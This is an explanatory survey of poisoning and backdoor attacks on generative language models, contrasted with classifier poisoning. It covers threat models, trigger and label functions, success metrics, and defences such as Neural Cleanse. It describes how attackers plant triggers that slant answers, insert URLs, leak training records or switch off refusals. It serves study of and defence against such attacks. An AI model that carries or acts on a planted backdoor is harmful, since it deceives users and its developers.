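# Poisoning attacks on generative language models: a threat model and taxonomy, and how they differ from poisoning a classifier

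## Poisoning, backdoors and threat models

A poisoning attack is an attempt to control how a machine-learning model behaves by interfering with its training. For example, a poisoned chatbot might answer questions about recipes, train times and tax forms as well as any rival, but portray one politician negatively whenever a user asks about him. The user has typed nothing unusual, and the company running the chatbot has not told it to take sides. The bias comes from examples that somebody slipped into its training data. A small number of examples may be enough. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, cites an attack called virtual prompt injection in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 40%.

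The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to mean any interference with a model during training, whether the attacker adds malicious data or changes the training process itself.

### Attacks on a finished model

Adversarial examples, prompt injections and jailbreaks do not change a model's training. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions road signs that a self-driving car misreads and spam that a filter lets through.

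Prompt injection exploits applications that feed a language model the developer's instructions and content fetched from outside in one stream. NIST traces many weaknesses of these applications to this lack of separate channels. A web page the model is meant to summarise can therefore contain a sentence worded as a command, and the model may act on it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get around restrictions on what the model will produce.

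Unlike these attacks, poisoning still affects the model after the attacker's input is gone. Once a malicious web page is taken down, the model is the same as before, but taking down a poisoned document after training doesn't remove its effect. That effect is already in the weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's output.

Despite its name, virtual prompt injection is a form of poisoning. The attacker never types the "prompt", but the model has learned to respond as if someone had. NIST notes that a phrase planted through poisoning can also act as a universal jailbreak. It works because an attacker planted it, whereas an ordinary jailbreak exploits a weakness that the developer failed to remove. A few cases are hard to classify, such as tampering with a document store that a model consults while it runs.

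### How a language model learns

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labeling an email as spam or a picture as showing a stop sign. Each training example is an input paired with its correct label.

A generative language model produces text piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text of *T* tokens is the product of these steps:

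$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each step of generation is a classification with the entire vocabulary as the labels. But the user receives a sequence, and there are too many acceptable sequences to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, and many of them would be good answers to the same question.

A generative language model can also work as a classifier, for example when a researcher asks it whether a film review is positive or negative and accepts only those two answers. An experiment on a "large language model" may therefore have tested only its choice between two labels.

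Developers train these models in stages, and the form of a training example changes from one stage to the next.

| Stage | One training example | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A passage of text, often from the web | Makes each token more probable given the tokens before it |
| Instruction tuning | A request, such as to summarise an article, with a good response | Makes that response more probable after that request |
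| Preference training | A request with two responses, one marked as better | Favours the better response over the other |
| Reinforcement learning | A request and a means of scoring answers, such as the correct result of a sum | Makes those of the model's own answers that score well more probable |

Pretraining needs no human labels, since the next token in the passage serves as the correct answer, but it needs so much text that nobody reads it all before training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) follows a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, or model weight, which came to 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

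Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, uses smaller and more carefully prepared datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows an openly published recipe, used 2.1 million examples for instruction tuning and 150,000 response pairs for preference training.

Preference data can influence a language model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). A newer form of reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking that a mathematical answer is correct. The dataset for this stage need not contain any responses for the model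 to copy.

Real pipelines can differ from the table in both their stages and their order. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report, which documents a family of open models, lists two further stages between pretraining and instruction tuning, midtraining and a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. Among the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines, Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference training, while one variant of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Saying that an attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't specify what kind of example the attacker wrote or how much training came afterwards. There may also be several attackers, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the case in which different attackers act at successive stages.

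### Backdoors and triggers

Some poisoning only lowers a model's overall performance. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of flipping labels in the training set.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only under a condition the attacker chose. The trigger is the feature of an input that meets this condition, such as an odd string of letters, a style of writing or a topic. Some researchers use "trojan" to mean much the same thing as "backdoor".

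Souly and colleagues, for example, trained models that wrote ordinary text until a particular phrase appeared, and gibberish after it. In a second experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Neither behaviour would be much use to a criminal, but the researchers chose them partly because they can measure them during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

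Backdoors worry security researchers because ordinary testing can miss them. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it, and without it the model performs as well as a clean one. According to NIST's glossary, a trojan's trigger must also be rare in normal use, or users will become suspicious. That requirement fits the gibberish phrase but fits the chatbot poorly, because the chatbot's attacker wants common questions about a politician to trigger slanted answers, and relies on each answer looking like something a model might have written anyway.

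### What a threat model is for

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, access and knowledge, against which people judge a system's security. (The word "model" here doesn't refer to the neural network.) Carlini and colleagues called for threat models in work on adversarial examples because, without one, nobody can properly test a claim that a defence works. The same reason applies to poisoning. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the weights, so no defence can be secure against every attacker. And if researchers claim a defence is secure without specifying an attacker, they can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim.

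In the threat model used by Souly and colleagues, the attacker can change a fixed number of training examples in any way, in either the pretraining data or the instruction-tuning data. The attacker wants a backdoor that works reliably when the trigger is present and leaves the model's behaviour and abilities intact when it is absent.

Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on whether the threat model gives the attacker a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed a fixed share, 0.1% in one case. For the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used. On that assumption, larger models seem harder to poison, because hardly anyone could plant so much text. Souly and colleagues instead counted documents, and found that 250 were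 enough for the gibberish backdoor at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model saw over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. One hundred documents were too few. The finding covers simple behaviours, and in the language-switching experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Comparing two attacks therefore starts with comparing their assumptions. An attack that succeeds half the time but needs a few web pages may be more alarming than one that succeeds 95% of the time but needs control of the whole training run. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes pretraining, which an outsider can reach by publishing on the web, from later stages, which require access most people lack.

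The threat model also determines which defences are useful. A filter for suspicious documents might stop an outsider who plants poisoned web pages, but it doesn't help a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger who trained a backdoor into it. That company needs a way to inspect the model. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model hasn't broken the defence, though it may well show that the defence is of limited use in practice.

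### The Johns Hopkins review

Researchers studying poisoning of language models often state their assumptions in terms that came from work on image classifiers, going back to BadNets, a 2017 attack on a road-sign classifier. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) aim to fix this terminology in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They argue that existing surveys of poisoning concentrate on images, while surveys of language-model security mention poisoning without going into detail.

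Their main complaint is that researchers use the same word, such as "stealthiness", for different things. Some papers call an attack stealthy if its poisoned text is hard to detect, others if it poisons only a small fraction of the data. An attack that inserts fluent sentences into a fifth of a dataset could be stealthy only in the first sense, while one that puts a nonsense word into a handful of examples could be stealthy only in the second. Some papers also use the word for other properties, such as normal performance on clean inputs.

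Researchers also disagree about what "poisoning" covers. Some use it only for altering data that a victim then trains on, while others include attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over. The two attacks require different access and different defences, so a reader who confuses them will misjudge who could carry out the attack.

Fendley and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for work in computer science and linguistics from 2018 onwards, including preprints. A paper had to contain at least one term from each of three lists: words for poisoning such as "backdoor" or "trojan", words for language models such as "GPT" or "LLaMA", and words for training such as "pretrain" or "SFT". They then screened titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full. They kept attacks that change a model's weights through pretraining or later training,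 including attacks on models that handle images as well as text. They excluded jailbreaks, other attacks through prompts or at test time, and attacks on the software around a model.

This left 65 papers, which they coded on 34 traits, including the models attacked, the share of data poisoned and whether the attacker trained the model. They count 35 of these papers as contributing to work on whether attacks survive defences, 23 on whether attacks survive further fine-tuning, and 27 on attacks that use concepts rather than fixed strings. A paper can count in several groups.

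According to the main text, the search matched keywords in a paper's abstract or introduction, but according to the appendix it matched them in the title or abstract. The authors also do not report how many papers the search returned, so nobody could repeat it exactly. The newest papers they cite date from 2024. More awkwardly, their case for a new vocabulary rests on text generation, but much of the evidence comes from classifiers, since many of the 65 papers demonstrate their attacks on sentiment analysis and other classification tasks.

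The resulting scheme describes an attack by four specifications and measures it by six metrics. The poison set is the data the attacker selects, which for the slanted chatbot would be questions about the politician. The trigger function is the change the attacker makes to an input to set off the behaviour, though the input may also be left unchanged. The poison behaviour is the change in output that the attacker wants, here an unflattering answer. Deployment covers whether the victim receives poisoned data or a poisoned model, and whether the attacker has to alter inputs once the model is in use. The poison set, trigger and behaviour can each use a fixed operation, such as matching or inserting a word, or a function that scores a text for a property such as topic or sentiment. The first metric is attack success rate. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs the attack is not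 meant to affect. Efficiency relates the attack's success to the amount of data poisoned. Persistence is how well the attack survives further training, defences or a change of task. Clean label is whether a human would accept the poisoned examples' labels as correct. Stealthiness now covers only how well the poisoned inputs or the poisoned model escape detection.

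## The threat model from image classification and where it fails for text generation

Much of the vocabulary of poisoning comes from research on image classifiers. In that research, an attacker alters some training images, and often their labels, so that the trained model mislabels images the attacker chooses.

### Attacks on signs, faces and animals

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who lacks the computing power to train a neural network and pays someone else to do it. The customer supplies the training data and specifies the network's layers, and the trainer returns the weights. The customer then tests the network on images withheld from the trainer and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer has to pass this test while making the network misclassify images that contain a trigger. The trainer may add training examples, change the training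 settings or write the weights by hand. The attack is therefore a form of model poisoning, although Gu and colleagues carried it out mainly by adding poisoned examples to the training set.

Gu and colleagues' best-known experiment used 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted a trigger onto copies of stop signs, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained a network on the resulting dataset.

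| Network | Average accuracy on clean images | Triggered stop signs classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The averages obscure a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, in the network trained with the bomb trigger. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed it.

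A simpler experiment with handwritten digits shows more clearly how the backdoor works. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In networks with this kind of backdoor, some pattern detectors in the first layer seemed to respond only to the trigger. The network had learned to recognize digits as usual, along with an easy extra rule about the corner pixel.

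Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less power. Their attacker can add a few examples to the training set but doesn't know the network or the rest of the data. The target is a face-recognition system that might control entry to a building, trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker wants anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses to be recognized as a chosen employee. For one pair of sunglasses, this worked more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images. Five were enough when the trigger was a single photograph, with slight variations.

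The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the dataset, but they all carried one person's label, and the average person had fewer than 500 images. The poison was therefore a sizeable part of what the network learned about that person, and the 0.01% figure makes the attack look more efficient than it is.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used neither a false label nor a trigger. Their attacker picks one test image, such as a photograph of a fish, and tries to make the network classify the unaltered photograph as a dog. The attacker makes an almost invisible change to a picture of a dog, so that the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the fish. A person who labels the altered picture will still correctly call it a dog. But training the network to classify this picture as a dog may lead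 it to classify images with similar representations as dogs too, including the fish.

This kind of attack suits someone who can't alter the input at test time. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but it can send its own emails, which may end up in the filter's training data.

When the victim retrained only the last layer of a network, a single poisoned image was enough in each of 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. These conditions favoured the attacker because, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of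 the time. The attacker also has to know the network's weights, unlike Chen and colleagues' attacker.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, compares attacks as different as these by describing each attacker under four headings. The stop-sign attack fits them as follows.

| Heading | What it covers | Stop-sign attack |
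|---|---|---|
| Goal | The kind of harm, the inputs affected and the wrong label wanted | Get stop signs with a sticker past the system as speed-limit signs, without disturbing its other work |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the training data, the model and the test inputs | All the training data and the whole model, but not the customer's test images |
| Capability | Which part of training the attacker influences, and which data the attacker can alter | The whole training run, and signs on the street |
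| Strategy | How the attacker works out the changes to the data | Paste a fixed patch and assign a false label |

Cinà and colleagues list three kinds of harm under "goal". An integrity attack gets something past the system while the system otherwise works normally. An availability attack makes the system useless to legitimate users, and a privacy attack extracts private information. They knew of no poisoning attack on privacy at the time.

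The headings depend on one another. An attacker who is paid to train a network, for instance, gains nothing by lowering its accuracy on ordinary images, because the customer would reject the network. Cinà and colleagues mention an availability attack that avoids this problem by making the model slower without changing its accuracy.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks by when the attacker has to act. It classes *Poison Frogs* as a training-only attack and the stop-sign attack as a backdoor, because someone must also put a sticker on the sign.

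Researchers use "targeted" in several ways. Cinà and colleagues call an attack targeted if it affects particular test inputs, and use "error-specific" for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label. Chen and colleagues use "targeted" for a backdoor that leads to a chosen label and leaves overall performance unchanged. Fendley and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims at a chosen label and untargeted if it aims at any wrong one. The formulas below use Fendley and colleagues' definitions.

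### The older model in symbols

Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal Y$ the set of possible outputs. In Fendley and colleagues' notation, the attacker chooses two functions:

$$\mathcal T:\mathcal X\to\mathcal X \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal L:\mathcal Y\to\mathcal Y$$

The trigger function $\mathcal T$ and the label function $\mathcal L$ turn a clean training example, with input $x$ and label $y$, into the poisoned pair $(\mathcal T(x),\mathcal L(y))$. In the stop-sign attack, $\mathcal T$ adds the sticker to the image and $\mathcal L$ changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit".

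After training, the attacker feeds the poisoned model $M_p$ a triggered test input and gets an output $y'=M_p(\mathcal T(x))$. A success function $\mathcal F$ scores this output. If $y$ is the correct label and $y_t$ is the attacker's target label, then

$$\mathcal F_{\text{untargeted}}(y,y')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y'\neq y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad
\mathcal F_{\text{targeted}}(y,y')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y'=y_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

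The attack success rate (ASR) is the average score over *n* triggered test inputs:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal F\big(y_i,\,M_p(\mathcal T(x_i))\big)$$

Suppose a training set has 1,000 road signs and the attacker poisons 50 of the stop signs, which is a poison rate of 5%. At test time the attacker puts stickers on 200 other stop signs. The model classifies 180 of them as speed-limit signs, 12 as warning signs and 8 as stop signs. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is 180/200, or 90%. The untargeted ASR is 192/200, or 96%, because it also counts the 12 stop signs misclassified as warning signs.

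Fendley and colleagues' formula for the ASR contains a slip, because it averages over test pairs after $\mathcal L$ has changed their labels. Read literally, it counts an untargeted attack as successful when the model's output differs from "speed limit". The 180 signs that the model misclassified as "speed limit", as the attacker wanted, would then count as failures, and the untargeted ASR would be 10%. The version above avoids this by keeping the original label.

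The notation covers the other image attacks too. For the face-recognition system, $\mathcal T$ adds the glasses and $\mathcal L$ replaces every name with one employee's. In the *Poison Frogs* attack, $\mathcal L$ leaves the label unchanged. $\mathcal T$ makes a faint change to a training image but is an identity trigger because it leaves the test image as it is.

### The first attacks on text

Early attacks on language models also fit this notation, because the models they attacked were classifiers. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), the attacker publishes a pretrained language model with poisoned weights. A victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on labelled examples, for instance to classify reviews as positive or negative. The trigger is a string that people rarely type, such as "cf". If a negative review contains the trigger, the classifier labels it positive. The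 strongest version succeeded up to 100% of the time, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's training data or settings.

In symbols, $\mathcal T$ inserts the string and $\mathcal L$ turns "negative" into "positive". With only two labels, the only wrong answer to a negative review is the attacker's target, so the targeted and untargeted success rates are the same. The paper's proposed defence also depends on labels, since it looks for possible trigger words by their frequency and the strength of their association with one output class.

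Goldblum and colleagues already noted in 2020 that backdoors "are not restricted to classifiers". They cite attacks that corrupted machine translation, made language models complete text offensively, or made models suggest insecure code. But they discuss such models only briefly, and add that adapting an attack on a classifier to them is "not always straightforward".

### Too many outputs, and too many good ones

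A digit classifier has ten possible outputs, so Gu and colleagues could test every pair of digits. A language model has 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, which gives about 10^1000 ways to substitute one reply for another, too many to test or even list.

A targeted attack also assumes that the attacker and the victim use the same list of labels. *BadNets* includes an early case in which they don't. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their network for US signs on Swedish signs, which came in five different classes. "Speed limit" was no longer an available output, so the attack had no target. They could measure only how much the trigger lowered accuracy, from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on triggered ones.

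A further problem is that a text generation request usually has many good answers. Suppose the slanted chatbot is asked to summarise an article about its politician, and the test set contains one human-written reference summary. Under the untargeted condition, the attack succeeds whenever the chatbot's summary differs from the reference. An unpoisoned chatbot would almost never reproduce the reference word for word, so it too would have an "attack success rate" near 100%. The targeted condition requires the chatbot to produce one exact string, so a hostile summary that differs from it by a comma would count as a failed attack.

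An attacker who wants a slanted summary of an article $x$ will accept any text from a set $S(x)$. In an attack on a classifier, the equivalent set contains every label except the correct one if the attack is untargeted, and a single label if it is targeted. For the summary, the set contains a vast number of texts that are about the article and unflattering. The attacker can't list them all, so they need a way to score a text for the property, which Fendley and colleagues call a meta-function.

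The label function has a related weakness. $\mathcal L$ takes only the label as its input, so it can't express "a slanted summary of this article". Suppose two articles have the same honest summary, "The minister opened a new hospital." One article mentions that the hospital opened two years late, and the other that nurses protested outside. Hostile summaries would emphasize the delay in the first case and the protest in the second, but $\mathcal L$ must return the same result for both because its input is the same. Where the honest summaries differ, $\mathcal L$ could make each of them sound more hostile, but it couldn't add a damaging fact that the honest summary had left out.

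Letting the function take both the input and the label, as $\mathcal L(x,y)$, easily fixes this problem. In the older literature, Gu and colleagues had already defined the attacker's chosen label as a function $l(x)$ of the input, so the output could depend on anything in the image. They also defined a trigger broadly, as any property of an input that the attacker chooses, which could include a topic as well as a sticker. The restriction to labels comes from Fendley and colleagues' notation, but the assumption that the result is one of a fixed number of classes does come from classification.

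### Small edits that change the meaning

The threat model from image classification assumes that the attacker's changes to an image don't change its correct label. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The untargeted condition relies on this assumption because it compares the classifier's output for the altered image with the correct label for the original. Clean-label attacks also rely on it, since the person who labels an altered picture of a dog must still see a dog.

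Such edits are easy to make in images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. In one attack, Chen and colleagues used photographs with random noise that changed pixel values by at most 5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In another, they blended the glasses into the training images at 20% strength, which made them hard to notice, and used them at full strength at test time.

An attacker can't insert a word at 20% strength, and Fendley and colleagues point out that inserting even a word as short as "no" can change the meaning of a text completely. For example, adding "no" before "complications" in the medical note "There were complications after surgery" reverses its meaning. If a model summarises the altered note correctly, its summary will disagree with the summary of the original, so it counts as a successful attack under the untargeted condition.

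This difference between images and text is one of degree. Changing a few pixels can turn a 30 into an 80 on a speed-limit sign, and adding a stray "cf" to the end of a review doesn't change its meaning. But the "cf" looks odd, and attackers usually want the poisoned text to pass as normal. Goldblum and colleagues note that poisoned inputs to language systems may have to be natural and grammatical. Attackers therefore tend to replace words with synonyms or rewrite whole sentences, and someone then has to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same.

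Computer code is an exception. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trigger hidden in "dead" code, the part of a program that never runs. The trigger can be long and obvious to a reader without changing how the program behaves. So even in text, the size of an edit doesn't determine how much it changes the meaning. The image-classification threat model can treat size and effect as the same thing only because small changes to a photograph rarely matter.

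### Training without input-label pairs

The older threat model covers more than one stage of training. Cinà and colleagues distinguish training from scratch, fine-tuning and outsourced training. In both the Swedish-sign experiment and the attack on pretrained weights, the victim retrains a model that the attacker has already poisoned. Goldblum and colleagues report that a basic backdoor often survives if the victim retrains only the last layer, but virtually disappears if the victim retrains the whole network.

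In each of these settings, the attacker wants the model to output a particular label, and the poisoned training examples normally carry labels of the same kind. For example, an attacker who wants the output "speed limit" labels the poisoned examples "speed limit".

Instruction tuning is the stage of language-model training closest to this arrangement, because each example includes a response like those the model will later produce. The notation describes a poisoned example well enough if we replace $\mathcal L(y)$ with $\mathcal L(x,y)$.

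The labels in preference training seem to fit this threat model even more closely, because each one only marks which of two responses is better, and an attacker can simply swap the mark. But the trained model outputs text, and no training example contains the instruction "write unflattering answers about this politician". The attacker has to produce that behaviour indirectly, by marking unflattering answers as better and relying on training to generalise from them.

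In reinforcement learning with a fixed rule, an attacker could change one of the correct answers that the rule checks against. The changed answer might be a single number, while the resulting behaviour might be a page of bad reasoning that leads to that number.

The threat model fits pretraining worst, because an article from the web has no label. For their gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues wrote whole documents, which had no original label $y$ for $\mathcal L$ to change and no natural boundary between input and answer. It's also unclear what a clean-label attack on pretraining would be, since the definition depends on whether a person would accept the label.

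### A defence that searches label by label

Defences can depend on these assumptions as much as attacks do. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tries to detect a backdoor in a trained classifier, starting from the idea that a backdoor lets a smaller change to the input cause a misclassification. For example, a small sticker is enough to make a backdoored classifier mistake a range of signs for speed-limit signs, which would otherwise take a fairly large change to the images.

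*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to images from all the other classes. The defender then compares the sizes of these changes. If nine digits each require changing about 100 pixels and the tenth requires changing only five, the tenth digit is probably the attacker's target. The comparison uses an anomaly index, which measures how far the size of a label's change lies from the median, relative to the usual spread. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

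The method needs one search per label, so three searches for the road signs and 1,283 for the face-recognition system. Researchers still run it this way. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on models that process images, set a limit of 300 optimisation steps for each class.

 

For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a defender could run one search for each token, but could not run one for every possible reply. At 300 steps per search, the token searches would take 30 million steps, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

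The main difficulty is that the size of an input change doesn't separate a backdoor from normal behaviour in a language model. In a road-sign classifier, a small change that causes every sign to be labelled a speed-limit sign is suspicious, because a clean classifier shouldn't respond that way. A language model that follows instructions is supposed to respond that way. Adding "Answer in German" to almost any request changes the whole reply, and adding "Reply only with the word yes" produces one chosen token. Short inputs with large effects exist for nearly every output.

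*Neural Cleanse*'s dependence on labels also limits it on images. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attack on an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers on which other people build classifiers. An encoder has no classes, so *Neural Cleanse* can't run on it directly. *BadEncoder* instead applied the defence to classifiers built from the poisoned encoder, and the anomaly index stayed below 2 every time. *Neural Cleanse* can therefore also miss a backdoor in an image classifier, the kind of model it was designed for.

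### Is a language model just a very large classifier?

Much of this can be answered, because each step of generation is itself a classification with the next token as the label. A pretraining document therefore has almost as many labels as tokens, and an attacker who writes the document chooses all of them. The list of 100,000 classes is long but finite, and the face-recognition system already had more than a thousand.

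A fixed target string fits this view exactly. Suppose the attacker wants a triggered input to produce the string $s=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$. That amounts to *k* targeted attacks in a row, each with one token as its target label:

$$p(s\mid\mathcal T(x))=\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(s_j\mid\mathcal T(x),s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})$$

Alternatively, we can treat the whole string as a single label. The definition of $\mathcal Y$ doesn't limit its size, so the targeted condition $y'=y_t$ applies to a paragraph as well as to "speed limit".

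This reply preserves much of the older threat model. It covers every attack that makes a language model choose between fixed answers or produce one exact text, such as a particular web address or a standard refusal. The trigger function still applies, and success can still be averaged over triggered test inputs. The reply also shows that Fendley and colleagues' contrast between classification and generation is too sharp as a claim about how the models compute. It doesn't refute their more careful claim that "targeted" and "untargeted" don't cover every case in which a model outputs a sequence of text.

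Even the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted have no fixed target string. In one experiment any gibberish counts as success, and in the other any German continuation does. The slanted summary has no target token either. The word "failed" may be hostile in one summary but fair in another, where the article reports that a bill failed. Describing the attack token by token would mean specifying the attacker's preferred next token after every possible beginning of every possible summary. Such a list exists in principle, but the only practical way to specify it is to say "make the summary unflattering", which is again a description of the set $S(x)$.

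An attack's success rate on single tokens is also a poor measure of its success on whole replies. If a poisoned model picks the attacker's token 99% of the time at each of 100 steps, it produces the full string only about 37% of the time. For a slanted summary, the single-token rate could instead understate the attack's success, because a model can miss the attacker's preferred word at many steps and still write something hostile.

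The test inputs also differ. Gu and colleagues could fix their test images in advance, and the network's label for one sign had no effect on its label for the next. A language model's input can't be fully fixed in advance, because after its opening words the model is responding partly to its own text. Software also often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same triggered request can produce a slanted reply once and a fair one the next time. A classifier that always returns its most probable label gives the same answer to the same image.

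The older notation needs two changes to describe the chatbot that slants its answers about a politician. The label function must take both the question and the honest answer as input, and the success condition must accept any answer in a set that nobody can list. The trigger function can stay the same because it leaves the user's question unchanged.

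## What the attacker wants and what the poisoned model does

Too many different outputs would count as a successful attack on a text generator to list them all, so researchers have to describe them. They often do so by the harm the texts would cause or the test that would detect them, without separating the two. The attacker's goal is the harm the attacker seeks, the poison behaviour is the change in the model's output, and the metric is the rule researchers use to score whether that change occurred.

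### One behaviour, several goals

Suppose a poisoned chatbot adds a web address to its answers. The attacker could be a shopkeeper who wants customers, a thief who has put a fake bank login page at that address, or a competitor who wants to drive users away by cluttering the answers. The chatbot behaves the same way in each case, and the obvious metric is the share of answers that contain the address. A researcher who finds the address in 30% of answers still doesn't know how many people bought something, lost a password or stopped using the chatbot.

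In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) planted both a web address and brand names. In their main case, an advertiser wants models to mention McDonald's, and the researchers counted the answers that contained the name. When a user asked one of the models for an unpopular opinion, it answered that McDonald's is a terrible fast-food chain. That answer counts as a success, although few advertisers would want it.

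The goal need not be harmful. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) presents the attack that turned a model's answers about a politician negative. It also describes a benign use of the same method, which makes a model reason step by step on reasoning problems without being asked.

### Four goals

For generative models, NIST's taxonomy adds a fourth goal, enabling misuse, to the three that Cinà and colleagues listed.

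**Loss of availability.** The attacker wants to stop legitimate users from using the system. Shu and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as how aeroplanes fly, and to give plausible-sounding reasons. A model that refuses enough questions is useless, although they describe the aim as making it less helpful. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, is a clearer case. Refusals can also serve a different goal. If a model refuses only questions about one party's election programme, the attacker probably wants to influence an election.

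**Loss of integrity.** The system keeps working, but its output serves the attacker. Examples are the chatbot that slants its answers about a politician and a model that recommends insecure code. Users have little reason to suspect anything because the answers are still fluent and relevant.

**Loss of privacy.** *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 attack on privacy in which the attacker adds mislabelled examples to the victim's training data. The attacker in *Privacy Backdoors* needs less access, because they publish a poisoned pretrained model and never touch the private data on which the victim fine-tunes it.

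The attacker already holds some records and wants to know whether the victim trained on them. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes about patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. The attacker trains a model to memorise the records, then publishes it. When the victim fine-tunes this model, the training reinforces the records that appear in the victim's data, while the model tends to forget the others. The attacker then queries the victim's model and checks the probability it assigns to each record.

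Wen and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, using personal records from an open dataset. The attacker could identify 4.9% of the victim's records with a clean pretrained model and 87.4% with a poisoned one, while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that the victim didn't have. Both models predicted ordinary text equally well after fine-tuning, so the victim would not have noticed the poisoning. The test favoured the attacker, because each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data and the attacker could see the model's probabilities as well as its text.

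**Enabling misuse.** The attacker wants the model to do something its developer forbade, such as help with a crime. Rando and Tramèr, whose work Fendley and colleagues review, poisoned the human preference data used in training so that a secret phrase would switch off a model's refusals. Anyone who knows the phrase can then add it to a forbidden request. The user here is the attacker or an accomplice, and the harm falls on somebody else rather than on the model's users or owner, as it does in the other three cases.

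### Concrete tasks and meta-tasks

Fendley and colleagues divide poison behaviours into two types. A concrete task is a fixed operation on the output, such as changing a classification to a chosen label or inserting a particular word. A meta-task is a property that the output must have, such as containing an insult. A function $\phi_o$ scores the output for that property on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score becomes the measure of success:

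$$\mathcal F(y,y')=\phi_o(y')$$

Here $y'$ is the poisoned model's output and $y$ is the reference answer. Because $y$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, nobody has to compare the output with a single approved text, which solves one problem with the slanted summary.

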